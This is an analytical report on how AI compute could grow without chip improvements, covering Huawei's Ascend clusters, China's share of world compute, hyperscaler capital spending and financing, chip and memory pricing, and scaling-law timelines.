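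The design can expand to 8,192 chips, which would equal roughly 17 to 23 GB300 racks. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) attributes the exhibited version's 4-bit speed to the full system, which should be about eight times as fast. Huawei planned to offer the Atlas 950 through its cloud service in China from 30 September and in other countries from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

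Adding up the chips' speeds overstates what such a large system can do. In Nvidia's rack and in CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips. It connects 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, and data travelling between distant chips has to share links that may be congested. Programmers must therefore keep most of the communication between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

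It is unclear how many chips Huawei's next system, the Atlas 960, will have. Epoch AI lists it with 15,488, but *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026), an article by China's state news agency Xinhua, gives a maximum of 4,096, up from 1,024. Huawei may have reduced its plans, or the two figures may refer to different levels of the system.

Evidence from real training runs is mixed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, large runs on such chips are possible, though they still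 use much less compute than the largest American ones.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat these could remove and worked out how much computing hardware the building could support. Blurred fan blades and a plume of water vapour suggested which buildings were running. They used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation.

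Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Another Epoch AI listing gives Colossus 2 almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to between 5% and 6%.

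Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's power at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Horinger site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

China's AI compute is not limited by a lack of data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that China has over 24 GW of data centres of all kinds, 43% as much as the 56 GW in the United States. The gap in AI compute is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

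Other estimates of China's share differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about an eighth, including foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about equal to the computing power of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026.

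### What would be different in a worldwide stall

China's build-out suggests that compute can keep growing even when chips hardly improve. It also shows that engineers find substitutes for scarce parts, and that the shortage can move from one part to another. SMIC's lithography has made Huawei's chips slower, but a memory shortage has done more to limit their number.

However, China's growth rate is a poor guide to how fast the rest of the world could grow, because much of China's growth comes from catching up. SMIC can copy methods that TSMC developed years ago, and CXMT is learning to make memory that three foreign companies already sell. Both still use foreign machines. If the leading companies stalled, they would have no one ahead to copy or buy from. They would also have less spare electricity than China.

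Huawei's most ambitious plan goes beyond copying mature techniques: it wants to stack two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. It says its first phone chip of this kind has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. In Epoch AI's yield example, about half of the two-layer phone chips would have two working dies, compared with about 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. Huawei does not plan to stack its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Chipmakers elsewhere could also stack logic if transistors stopped shrinking, but Nvidia is already expected to do so in 2028, which would use up some of the possible gain.

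Political decisions can also change China's supply of computing power without any change in what SMIC or CXMT can make, which would not be possible if chips had stopped improving for technical reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, and more than three times as much as Huawei's 2026 output.

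China's small share of world compute is therefore a bad guide to how much compute growth would slow if chips stopped improving worldwide. Huawei falls further behind each year partly because Nvidia's chips keep improving, and that improvement would end. TSMC and the large memory makers would keep their EUV tools and could buy more, so they could expand production without the extra exposures and lost dies that SMIC has to accept.

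## What would growth at a flat price cost, and who could pay?

At a flat price, buyers who want ten times as much compute have to spend ten times as much money. The largest American buyers already spend more on new equipment and buildings than their businesses bring in, and that income grows only about 23% a year. Loans, share sales and AI revenue could pay for faster growth, but they probably couldn't sustain 1.6-fold annual growth for many years, and could hardly sustain 2.5-fold growth at all. Shortages could also raise the price, and lower supplier profits could later cause a one-time drop.

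### From $730 billion to 5% of world output

How much compute buyers get depends on how much they spend and how far each dollar goes:

*growth in compute bought = growth in spending × improvement in FLOP per dollar*

If the price is flat, the last factor is 1, and purchases of compute grow exactly as fast as spending.

In early 2026, Patel's firm forecast about $600 billion in capital expenditure that year by the four largest US buyers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the companies' own guidance had reached $720–740 billion by October. They spent $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) says their 2026 total will be nearly three times the 2024 total.

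Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary servers. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put AI's share at roughly 75%, which would be about $550 billion for the four companies. Other companies buy AI chips too, and Epoch AI estimates that total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

World output is about $120 trillion a year. If the four companies' AI spending rose tenfold from $550 billion, it would reach $5.5 trillion, or nearly 5% of world output. The table shows how soon that would happen.

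| Growth of compute purchases per year | Spending needed in 2028, flat price | Spending needed in 2030, flat price | Time until spending is tenfold, flat price | Time if prices fall 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $3.4 trillion | $21 trillion | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| 1.6-fold | $1.4 trillion | $3.6 trillion | 4.9 years | 17 years |
| 1.25-fold | $0.9 trillion | $1.3 trillion | 10.3 years | Never, because spending could fall |

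Falling prices matter most when growth is slow. They delay the tenfold point by only a year and a half at 2.5-fold growth, but by 12 years at 1.6-fold growth, because most of the slower growth comes from cheaper compute. Growth in the world economy would also make the slowest path easier to afford. If world output rose 5% a year in dollars, $5.5 trillion would be less than 3% of it after ten years.

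The electricity figures lead to similar sums. If chips stopped improving, compute growth of 1.6-fold a year would require about 111 GW more IT power at the start of 2030 than at the start of 2026. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, and The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives the same figure as an upper estimate. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the added capacity would cost about $5.6 trillion over four years. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would cost almost $15 trillion over three years.

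Analysts do not expect that much spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the big cloud companies' spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1–1.2 trillion until 2030. Even if all of it went to AI, the $4.2 trillion total for 2026 to 2029 would cover about three quarters of the cost of 1.6-fold growth. Smaller buyers might supply the rest.

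Level spending would still add a lot of compute for a few years, because the existing stock is young. Suppose a fixed share of this spending goes to compute, a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before until 2026, and the price stays flat after that. If owners retired nothing, spending at the consensus forecast would multiply the stock about 4.5-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, but annual growth would slow from about 80% in 2027 to 25% in 2030.

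### A 2022 forecast that used a constant price

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, did a calculation like this before ChatGPT existed. They started from a trend OpenAI had published in 2018, in which the compute of the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. They assumed that buyers could get as many chips as they were willing to pay for, and that compute would always cost what Google then charged for its TPU v3 chips. This was about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the work that a machine performing 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day.

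At this price, OpenAI's GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million to train. On this trend, the cost of a single training run would have reached over $450 million by the end of 2021. In October 2022, it would have passed the $3.5 billion cost of the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory. In May 2023, it would have passed the $13 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026, it would have passed US GDP.

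Lohn and Musser then let the price fall. With 11.5-fold growth, this moved the date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two.

They also tested the assumption that the supply of chips was unlimited. They estimated that data centres added about 35 million accelerators each year and that each lasted three years. By December 2025, one training run would have needed all of them for three years. As they suspected, their chip count was far too high. The five largest sellers sold only 2.7 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, though each was much faster than the chips of 2021.

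Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and perhaps already had. They were right about that. Continuing the trend to June 2026 would have required a training run of about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4. Training compute for notable models has instead grown about 4.1-fold a year.

The price did not stay constant either. An H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour in December 2025. At full speed, that is about $50 per petaFLOPS-day, a ninth of the price in the forecast. The comparison is rough because the forecast used Google's advertised price, while the H100 figure is a market price. But even a ninefold drop in price would have delayed the limit by less than a year if compute had kept growing on the old trend. The main reason the limit did not arrive on time is that compute grew more slowly than the forecast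 assumed.

Lohn and Musser were less successful in predicting what developers would do next. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications, and advised governments to invest in researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on compute. Companies have improved their algorithms but have also multiplied their spending. Assuming a constant price, we can calculate that a growth rate has to fall, but not how far. Growth slowed from 11.5-fold to 4.1-fold a year, which still allowed very large increases.

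### How large earlier booms were

Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI. American telecoms companies invested slightly less at the peak of the dot-com boom, a little over 1% of GDP. Economic historians estimate that British railway construction reached around 7% of national income at its peak in 1847.

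Lohn and Musser compare AI with the Apollo programme, which they say cost 2.2% of GDP a year. They seem to have confused GDP with the federal budget. At its peak, Apollo took about 2.2% of the federal budget but only about 0.4% of GDP, so AI infrastructure is already a much larger part of the American economy than Apollo was.

A tenfold rise in AI spending would be closer to Britain's railway boom, but worldwide. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to roads, so AI would take about a fifth of all investment. Britain showed that a rich country can briefly devote this much to one technology, but its railway investment fell sharply soon after the peak. A tenfold rise in AI spending that lasted only a year or two would add much less compute than a sustained one.

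### When spending overtook cash flow

Until recently, the big technology companies paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the money left from customers' payments after running costs. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated from company accounts that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year. If both trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

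Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their cash flow was $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow before in records going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left over.

Free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) turned negative at Alphabet and Meta well before Epoch AI's trends predicted. Alphabet's was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, compared with a prediction of early 2027. Meta's was negative in the third quarter of 2026, a year earlier than predicted.

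Some of the cash shortfall was temporary. 王 (2026) notes in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that Alphabet's third-quarter deficit of $9.1 billion included a $5.2 billion EU fine and the cost of stockpiling TPUs for sale. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion in free cash flow, but late deliveries by outside data-centre suppliers had kept its spending below plan. Amazon had by far the largest deficit, $33.5 billion in one quarter.

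All five companies remained profitable, because accounts spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. The shortage of cash has nevertheless led them to spend less on buying back their own shares. Ehsan reports an 83% cut, to $13.6 billion. Including dividends, they paid shareholders $50.6 billion in nine months. Stopping these payments would cover only 9% of their capital spending, so they can raise little more money this way.

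They are therefore raising outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017. FactSet (2026) lists large leases as another growing source of funding. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts expect the five companies' yearly capital spending to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their cash flow by about $340 billion. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the research firm Arete expects a $600 billion funding gap for the largest cloud companies.

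Investors have become more nervous. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% in a day after its October results. Meta's fell 7%, although its revenue beat expectations and it had over $82 billion in cash and securities. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) argues that such reactions matter because the boom now depends on outside investors. So far, these reactions have not slowed the boom. Amazon, Google and Meta all plan to spend heavily in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest buyers will probably spend $1 trillion in total.

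If the price of compute stayed flat, companies that paid for everything from operating cash flow could increase their purchases only as fast as that cash flow grew. At 23% a year, a tenfold increase would take 11 years. For purchases to grow 1.6-fold a year, outside investors would have to cover a rapidly widening gap between spending and cash flow. Suppose the five companies spend $780 billion in 2026 and have $750 billion in operating cash flow. At those growth rates, they would need about $6.4 trillion from outside investors from 2027 to 2030, more than half the value of all US corporate bonds outstanding today.

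Cash flow could grow faster than 23%, because AI investments are meant to earn money. Epoch AI warns that its trend lines don't account for this. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud revenue rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. But cloud services bring in only part of these companies' revenue. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) reports that total revenue at the four largest hyperscalers grew by an average of 16.5% in 2025, while their capital spending grew 60%.

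王 reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. That recovery is much easier if their spending levels off after 2027, as analysts expect. If the price of compute stays flat, their purchases of compute would then level off too.

### Borrowing against future AI revenue

AI developers buy most of their compute by signing long contracts, which their suppliers and lenders use to raise money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that funds data centres for Anthropic. When Anthropic announced the data centres in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion.

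The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. It repays the loans from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by having the equipment sold or leased to someone else. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

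Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the cheaper loans are also repaid first. Another $15.2 billion, which Google supports in a similar way, pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Together, the chips and buildings cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to Patel's figure of $50 billion.

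Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth, while The Information presents capital as the main bottleneck. For 2026, Epoch AI's view fits the evidence better, because chipmakers can't meet demand from customers who have already found the money. But the supplier guarantees are weaker than they look, because if demand for AI collapsed, Anthropic might stop paying at the same time as the used chips became hard to sell and Broadcom's sales fell.

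At the end of September, Alphabet was also committed under long contracts to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet begun. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come from customers. These contracts make spending more predictable, but they don't add new money, because a cloud company's contracted revenue still has to come from an AI developer or another customer.

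AI's users eventually have to pay for most of this growth. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. In early 2026, Patel estimated that Anthropic would need $40 billion of compute to earn another $60 billion of revenue. Renting a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion a year, so each gigawatt would bring in about $15 billion of revenue.

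At the same revenue per gigawatt, a tenfold expansion of AI's hardware, from 20 GW to 200 GW, would require revenue of about $3 trillion a year. In the first half of 2026, the two developers' combined revenue was running at a little over $70 billion a year. Some of the hardware would serve other purposes, such as choosing advertisements, which earn money in other ways. Even so, the expansion would require revenue growth on a scale that no industry has achieved.

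Better software would make growth easier to pay for. A more efficient model serves more customers on the same hardware, so revenue per gigawatt can rise even if chips don't improve. Meta says its Muse agent is expensive to run and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But competition may force companies to pass much of that saving on to users, so lower costs do not guarantee higher revenue.

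A stall would also make chips better security for loans. If compute gets 29% cheaper and 5% of chips wear out each year, a group of chips is worth 14% of its purchase price after five years. At a flat price it would be worth 77%. Lenders could then give borrowers longer to repay. A $1 billion loan at 5.75% costs about $236 million a year to repay over five years, but $159 million over eight. The same yearly payments could repay almost 50% more debt over eight years. That would pay for about one more year of 1.6-fold growth, but only once lenders were convinced that no better chip was coming.

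### What could lower the price

All these sums assume that the price of compute stays flat. Sellers could lower it without improving the chips by accepting less profit. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80% of the B200's price after production costs, which implies a price of about $32,000.

The possible saving on a whole data centre is smaller, because the buyer also pays for much else. Consider a site with 100,000 H100s, using round prices:

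| Cost per H100 | Price | Lowest conceivable price |
|---|---|---|
| Server, including the chip | $33,800 | $3,400 |
| Networking | $10,200 | $10,200 |
| Land, building, power and cooling | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $49,000 | $18,600 |

If 90% of the server's price is avoidable profit, as in the right-hand column, removing it all would save 62% of the total, so about 60% is a reasonable upper limit on the saving. A buyer with a fixed budget could then afford 2.6 times as much compute. That equals only about one year of growth at 2.5-fold a year, or two years at 1.6-fold.

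The real saving would be smaller. The parts of an H200 cost about $3,480, and those of an H100 should cost less because it has less memory. If Nvidia sold an H100 for $7,000 instead of $25,000, about half the price would be left to cover design costs and profit. The buyer would save $18,000 of the $49,000, or 37%, and could afford about 1.6 times as much compute.

Competition has begun to put pressure on these profits. Google now sells TPU systems to outside customers, and those sales contributed to its cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026. A stall would probably increase the pressure, because rivals would have time to catch up with a design that no longer changed. But competition can lower prices this way only until the profits are gone.

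Once chipmakers have written off the cost of a fab, which takes several years, they could also charge less for its wafers and still make money. The fab accounts for a large part of the cost of an advanced wafer. If fabs and machines made up half the $6,400 cost of a B200, removing that half would lower the chip's price by a tenth.

But few fabs would be old enough while output was growing quickly. If output grew 1.6-fold a year, less than 10% of capacity would be more than five years old, compared with a third at 1.25-fold growth. This saving would therefore arrive only after expansion had slowed, and it too would come only once.

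Learning is the only one of these savings that could continue. Manufacturers tend to get better at making a product the more of it they have made. Wright's law, a rule of thumb from aircraft production, describes this as a fixed percentage reduction in cost each time total output to date doubles:

*cost per unit = cost of the first unit × (total output to date)^(−b)*

If each doubling cuts the cost by 10%, b is about 0.15. The cost then falls 13% a year if output grows 2.5-fold a year, 7% at 1.6-fold growth and 3% at 1.25-fold. If output stays level, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the annual savings shrink towards zero.

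The 10% is only an illustration, and it may be too high. Chips became cheaper largely because engineers made transistors smaller, which would stop if the process node stalled. Higher yields would still help, but yield can't exceed 100%. Production cost is also only about a fifth of a B200's price, so a 7% fall in that cost would lower the price by little more than 1%, unless Nvidia reduced its profit in proportion.

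### What could raise it

Scarcity works in the opposite direction. If buyers increase their spending faster than factories can increase output, the additional money raises the price:

*change in price = growth in spending ÷ growth in compute supplied*

We estimated that the supply of AI chips could grow about 36% a year once AI uses most of the world's EUV tools. If spending then grew 1.6-fold a year, the price of compute would rise about 18% a year. Buyers would pay the amount shown in the table at the beginning for 1.6-fold growth but get only 1.36-fold. Lohn and Musser report that shortages in 2021 pushed the price of some GPUs to two or three times the normal retail price.

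TSMC has been raising its prices. TechNode reports that the company planned to charge up to 15% more for N3 wafers in the second half of 2026, because customers wanted more than the 160,000–175,000 a month it could make. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that for 2027 the company was considering a basic rise of 5–10% on advanced nodes, and a further 10–15% for customers who wanted more capacity than they had originally ordered.

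TSMC says it bases prices on long-term customer value rather than short-term market conditions. *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026) attributes the 2027 price rise mainly to more expensive materials and equipment and to the cost of building fabs in the United States, Japan and Germany. If so, expansion itself is raising wafer prices, and they may not fall when the shortage ends.

These price rises matter little to buyers of AI chips. The processor dies make up less than 15% of the cost of making a B200, or less than $960. If TSMC imposed both the 15% rise and the full 25% rise, the dies would cost up to $420 more, about 1% of the chip's price. The rises are harder on companies that make cheap chips. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) says some Taiwanese chip designers may drop products because they can't pass on the increase.

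TechSpot also reports that TSMC now sets a credit limit for each customer and asks for cash in advance on orders above it. Advance payment could matter more to AI companies than the price rises, because a developer that relies on borrowed money would have to borrow it earlier.

Memory is a more expensive problem. It accounts for $2,900 of the cost of making a B200. If memory prices doubled and Nvidia passed on only the additional cost, the chip's price would rise by 9%. If Nvidia kept its gross margin at 80%, the price would rise by 45%, to about $46,500. The size of the increase would depend on how much competition Nvidia faced.

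Memory may also be an early example of what a stall does to prices. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thinks memory makers have gained unprecedented power over prices. Jefferies gives two long-term reasons. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what fits on a chip, has effectively ended for memory, and only three suppliers are left. When makers can no longer get many more bits from each wafer, they need new factories to relieve a shortage, which take years to build. The stall is only part of the explanation, because the industry also failed to build after its losses in 2023.

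Lower profits at Nvidia might therefore not help buyers much. TSMC and the memory makers supply parts that nobody else can make in sufficient quantity, and they charge far less than AI companies would be willing to pay. If customers forced Nvidia to cut its prices, these suppliers could raise theirs and keep part of the difference.

The price increases and the savings would probably come at different times. While spending is growing faster than factories can expand, the price is likely to rise. Once spending had slowed, profits would shrink and paid-off fabs would become common. A buyer with a level budget might then get the 37% saving and buy 1.6 times as much compute each year as before. After that, the amount bought each year would grow only by the small gains from learning.

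## How long could this sustain methods that depend on scale?

If chips stopped improving, compute could keep growing for decades, but each gain in AI from compute alone would take several times as long as it does now. By one forecast, the largest training systems will become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. At the growth rates that factories and budgets could support without better chips, the next 2,000-fold increase would take at least 16 years, and more likely 25 to 40. How much AI progress slowed would depend mostly on whether algorithms could keep improving without increasing amounts of compute for experiments.

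### Equal steps need equal multiples

Researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, to describe how models improve with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability score and relates it to compute with a straight line:

*capability = k × log(training compute) + b*

Here k is the capability gained each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and b depends on how good the training methods are. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 units of compute to 100 adds as much capability as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as many additional chips.

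The Epoch Capabilities Index is a score of this kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts its increase at about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points and a 2,000-fold increase adds about 49. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

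Progress therefore slows when the stock of chips grows by the same amount every year. If factories add one unit a year to a stock that starts at one unit, the stock doubles in the first year, but the next three doublings take two, four and eight years. Each doubling adds the same 4.5 points.

The table shows how long a tenfold and a 2,000-fold increase take at different rates. Only the top two rates and the 1.4-fold rate rely on better chips.

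| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to tenfold | Years to 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.55-fold | Largest training systems, 2022–2026 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 2.5-fold | AI computing power sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1.6-fold | Number of chips in leading clusters, 2019–2025 | 4.9 | 16 |
| 1.4-fold | Level spending while compute gets cheaper | 6.8 | 23 |
| 1.36-fold | Chip output once AI uses most EUV tools | 7.5 | 25 |
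| 1.3-fold | A lower estimate of growth in chip output | 8.8 | 29 |
| 1.23-fold | Operating cash flow of the largest buyers | 11 | 37 |
| 1.1-fold | Spending that grows 10% a year | 24 | 80 |

Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while. In the first section's example, a larger share of the world's chips, a longer run and better utilisation together made a run 30 times as large. More chips would have to provide the remaining 67-fold increase, which would take 9 years if the stock grew 1.6-fold a year, or 16 years at 1.3-fold. But developers are already using up some of these gains. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which are close to their useful limit.

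### When budgets stop growing

In the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) calculates what happens when companies can no longer raise their spending. The post starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. By 2024, the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s and 10^20 FLOP/s. For 2026, Nesov expected 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at the Abilene site in Texas, with 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is about 160 times the speed of GPT-4's system after four years, or growth of 3.55 times a year.

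Better value for money accounted for only about 1.4-fold a year of this, and larger budgets accounted for the rest. Nesov estimated that a leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22–28 billion in 2026, a 2.35-fold increase each year. On that trend, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible, and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then.

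If spending levels off after 2028, compute can grow only as fast as it gets cheaper, which is 1.4-fold a year. It would then take until about 2050 to repeat the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028. Lower supplier profits would bring that date forward by less than three years.

Nesov also expects the second 2,000-fold increase to achieve less than the first, because developers will run short of text. The largest disclosed training sets contained 36 to 40 trillion tokens. A 2028 model that used a small part of its parameters for each token, as many efficient models do, might need 1,400 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute. Developers can repeat a text about five times with little loss and up to 15 times with some benefit, but even 15 repetitions would not supply enough. They could use the compute for video or reinforcement learning instead, but the returns are harder to predict.

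### The same forecasts without better chips

A commenter on Nesov's post argued that the calculation should start with factories instead of budgets. The commenter multiplied speed per square millimetre, the area of chips produced and the share of those chips that one training run uses, much like the five-factor equation in the first section. The commenter expected these to grow 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year for about three years, or 3.3-fold a year combined. After that, the share could not grow further. Chip output would grow about 1.3-fold a year and speed 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold combined. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 23.

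AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's N3 wafers in 2026, so its room to displace other products has shrunk quickly. The reader had thought AI had plenty of room because it used only 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity.

The factory and budget calculations nearly agree if spending grows 10% a year and compute gets 1.4 times cheaper each year, which together make compute grow 1.54-fold a year. They differ widely if chips stop improving and the price of compute stays flat. The factory calculation then gives 1.3-fold growth a year, so a 2,000-fold increase would take 29 years. The budget calculation gives 1.1-fold growth if spending still rises 10% a year, so the same increase would take 80 years. If spending is level, new systems don't get any bigger.

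The difference depends on whether customers pay for the additional chips. Factories would stop expanding this fast if customers raised their spending by only 10% a year. The 1.3-fold path therefore requires buyers to increase their budgets by 30% a year for decades, which is somewhat faster than the largest buyers' cash flow has grown.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

Nesov estimated that the largest system in 2026 would be equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Colossus 2 has about that much compute, although Nesov expected the largest system to be at Abilene. Nesov's cost estimate was probably too low. Anthropic's recent data centres cost $45 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate a site with Colossus 2's 946 megawatts would cost around $43 billion.

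Companies have also raised their budgets greatly. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026 and Google $195–205 billion, so either could pay for a $140 billion system with less than a year's spending. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will invest a total of $957 billion for all purposes in 2026 and 60% more in 2027.

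Larger budgets would postpone the limit only briefly. If the cost of the largest system rises 2.35-fold a year, a company that can afford twice as much as Nesov assumed can stay on the trend for about ten more months. If the price of compute stayed flat, the cost would have to rise 3.55-fold a year, and doubling the budget would add less than seven months. At that rate, a largest system costing $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing about $315 billion in 2028 and almost $4 trillion in 2030.

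The 2028 system may also be late. Nesov forecasts a system equivalent to 15 million H100s that year, while Epoch AI expects the two largest sites to have the equivalent of around 3.5 million each in early 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach 15 million in spring 2029, though a developer could get there sooner by linking several sites.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion for the industry as a whole. Once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if total AI capital spending more than doubles annually, even if chips keep improving. If the price of compute stayed flat, purchases would have to quadruple each year. But Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of compute would keep growing for years and researchers can keep training new models on what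 they have.

### Larger projects take longer

Compute growth could slow before the money runs out, because larger projects take longer to finish. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI (2025) estimate that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it.

They argue that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting AI systems earn, and then decide about the next one. The wait gets longer as renting spare chips stops being enough and projects require new data centres, power plants and fabs.

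| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

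In 2025, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that the longer waits would delay this to around 2035. Growth would then average about 1.5-fold a year over the ten years, even if investors remained willing to pay.

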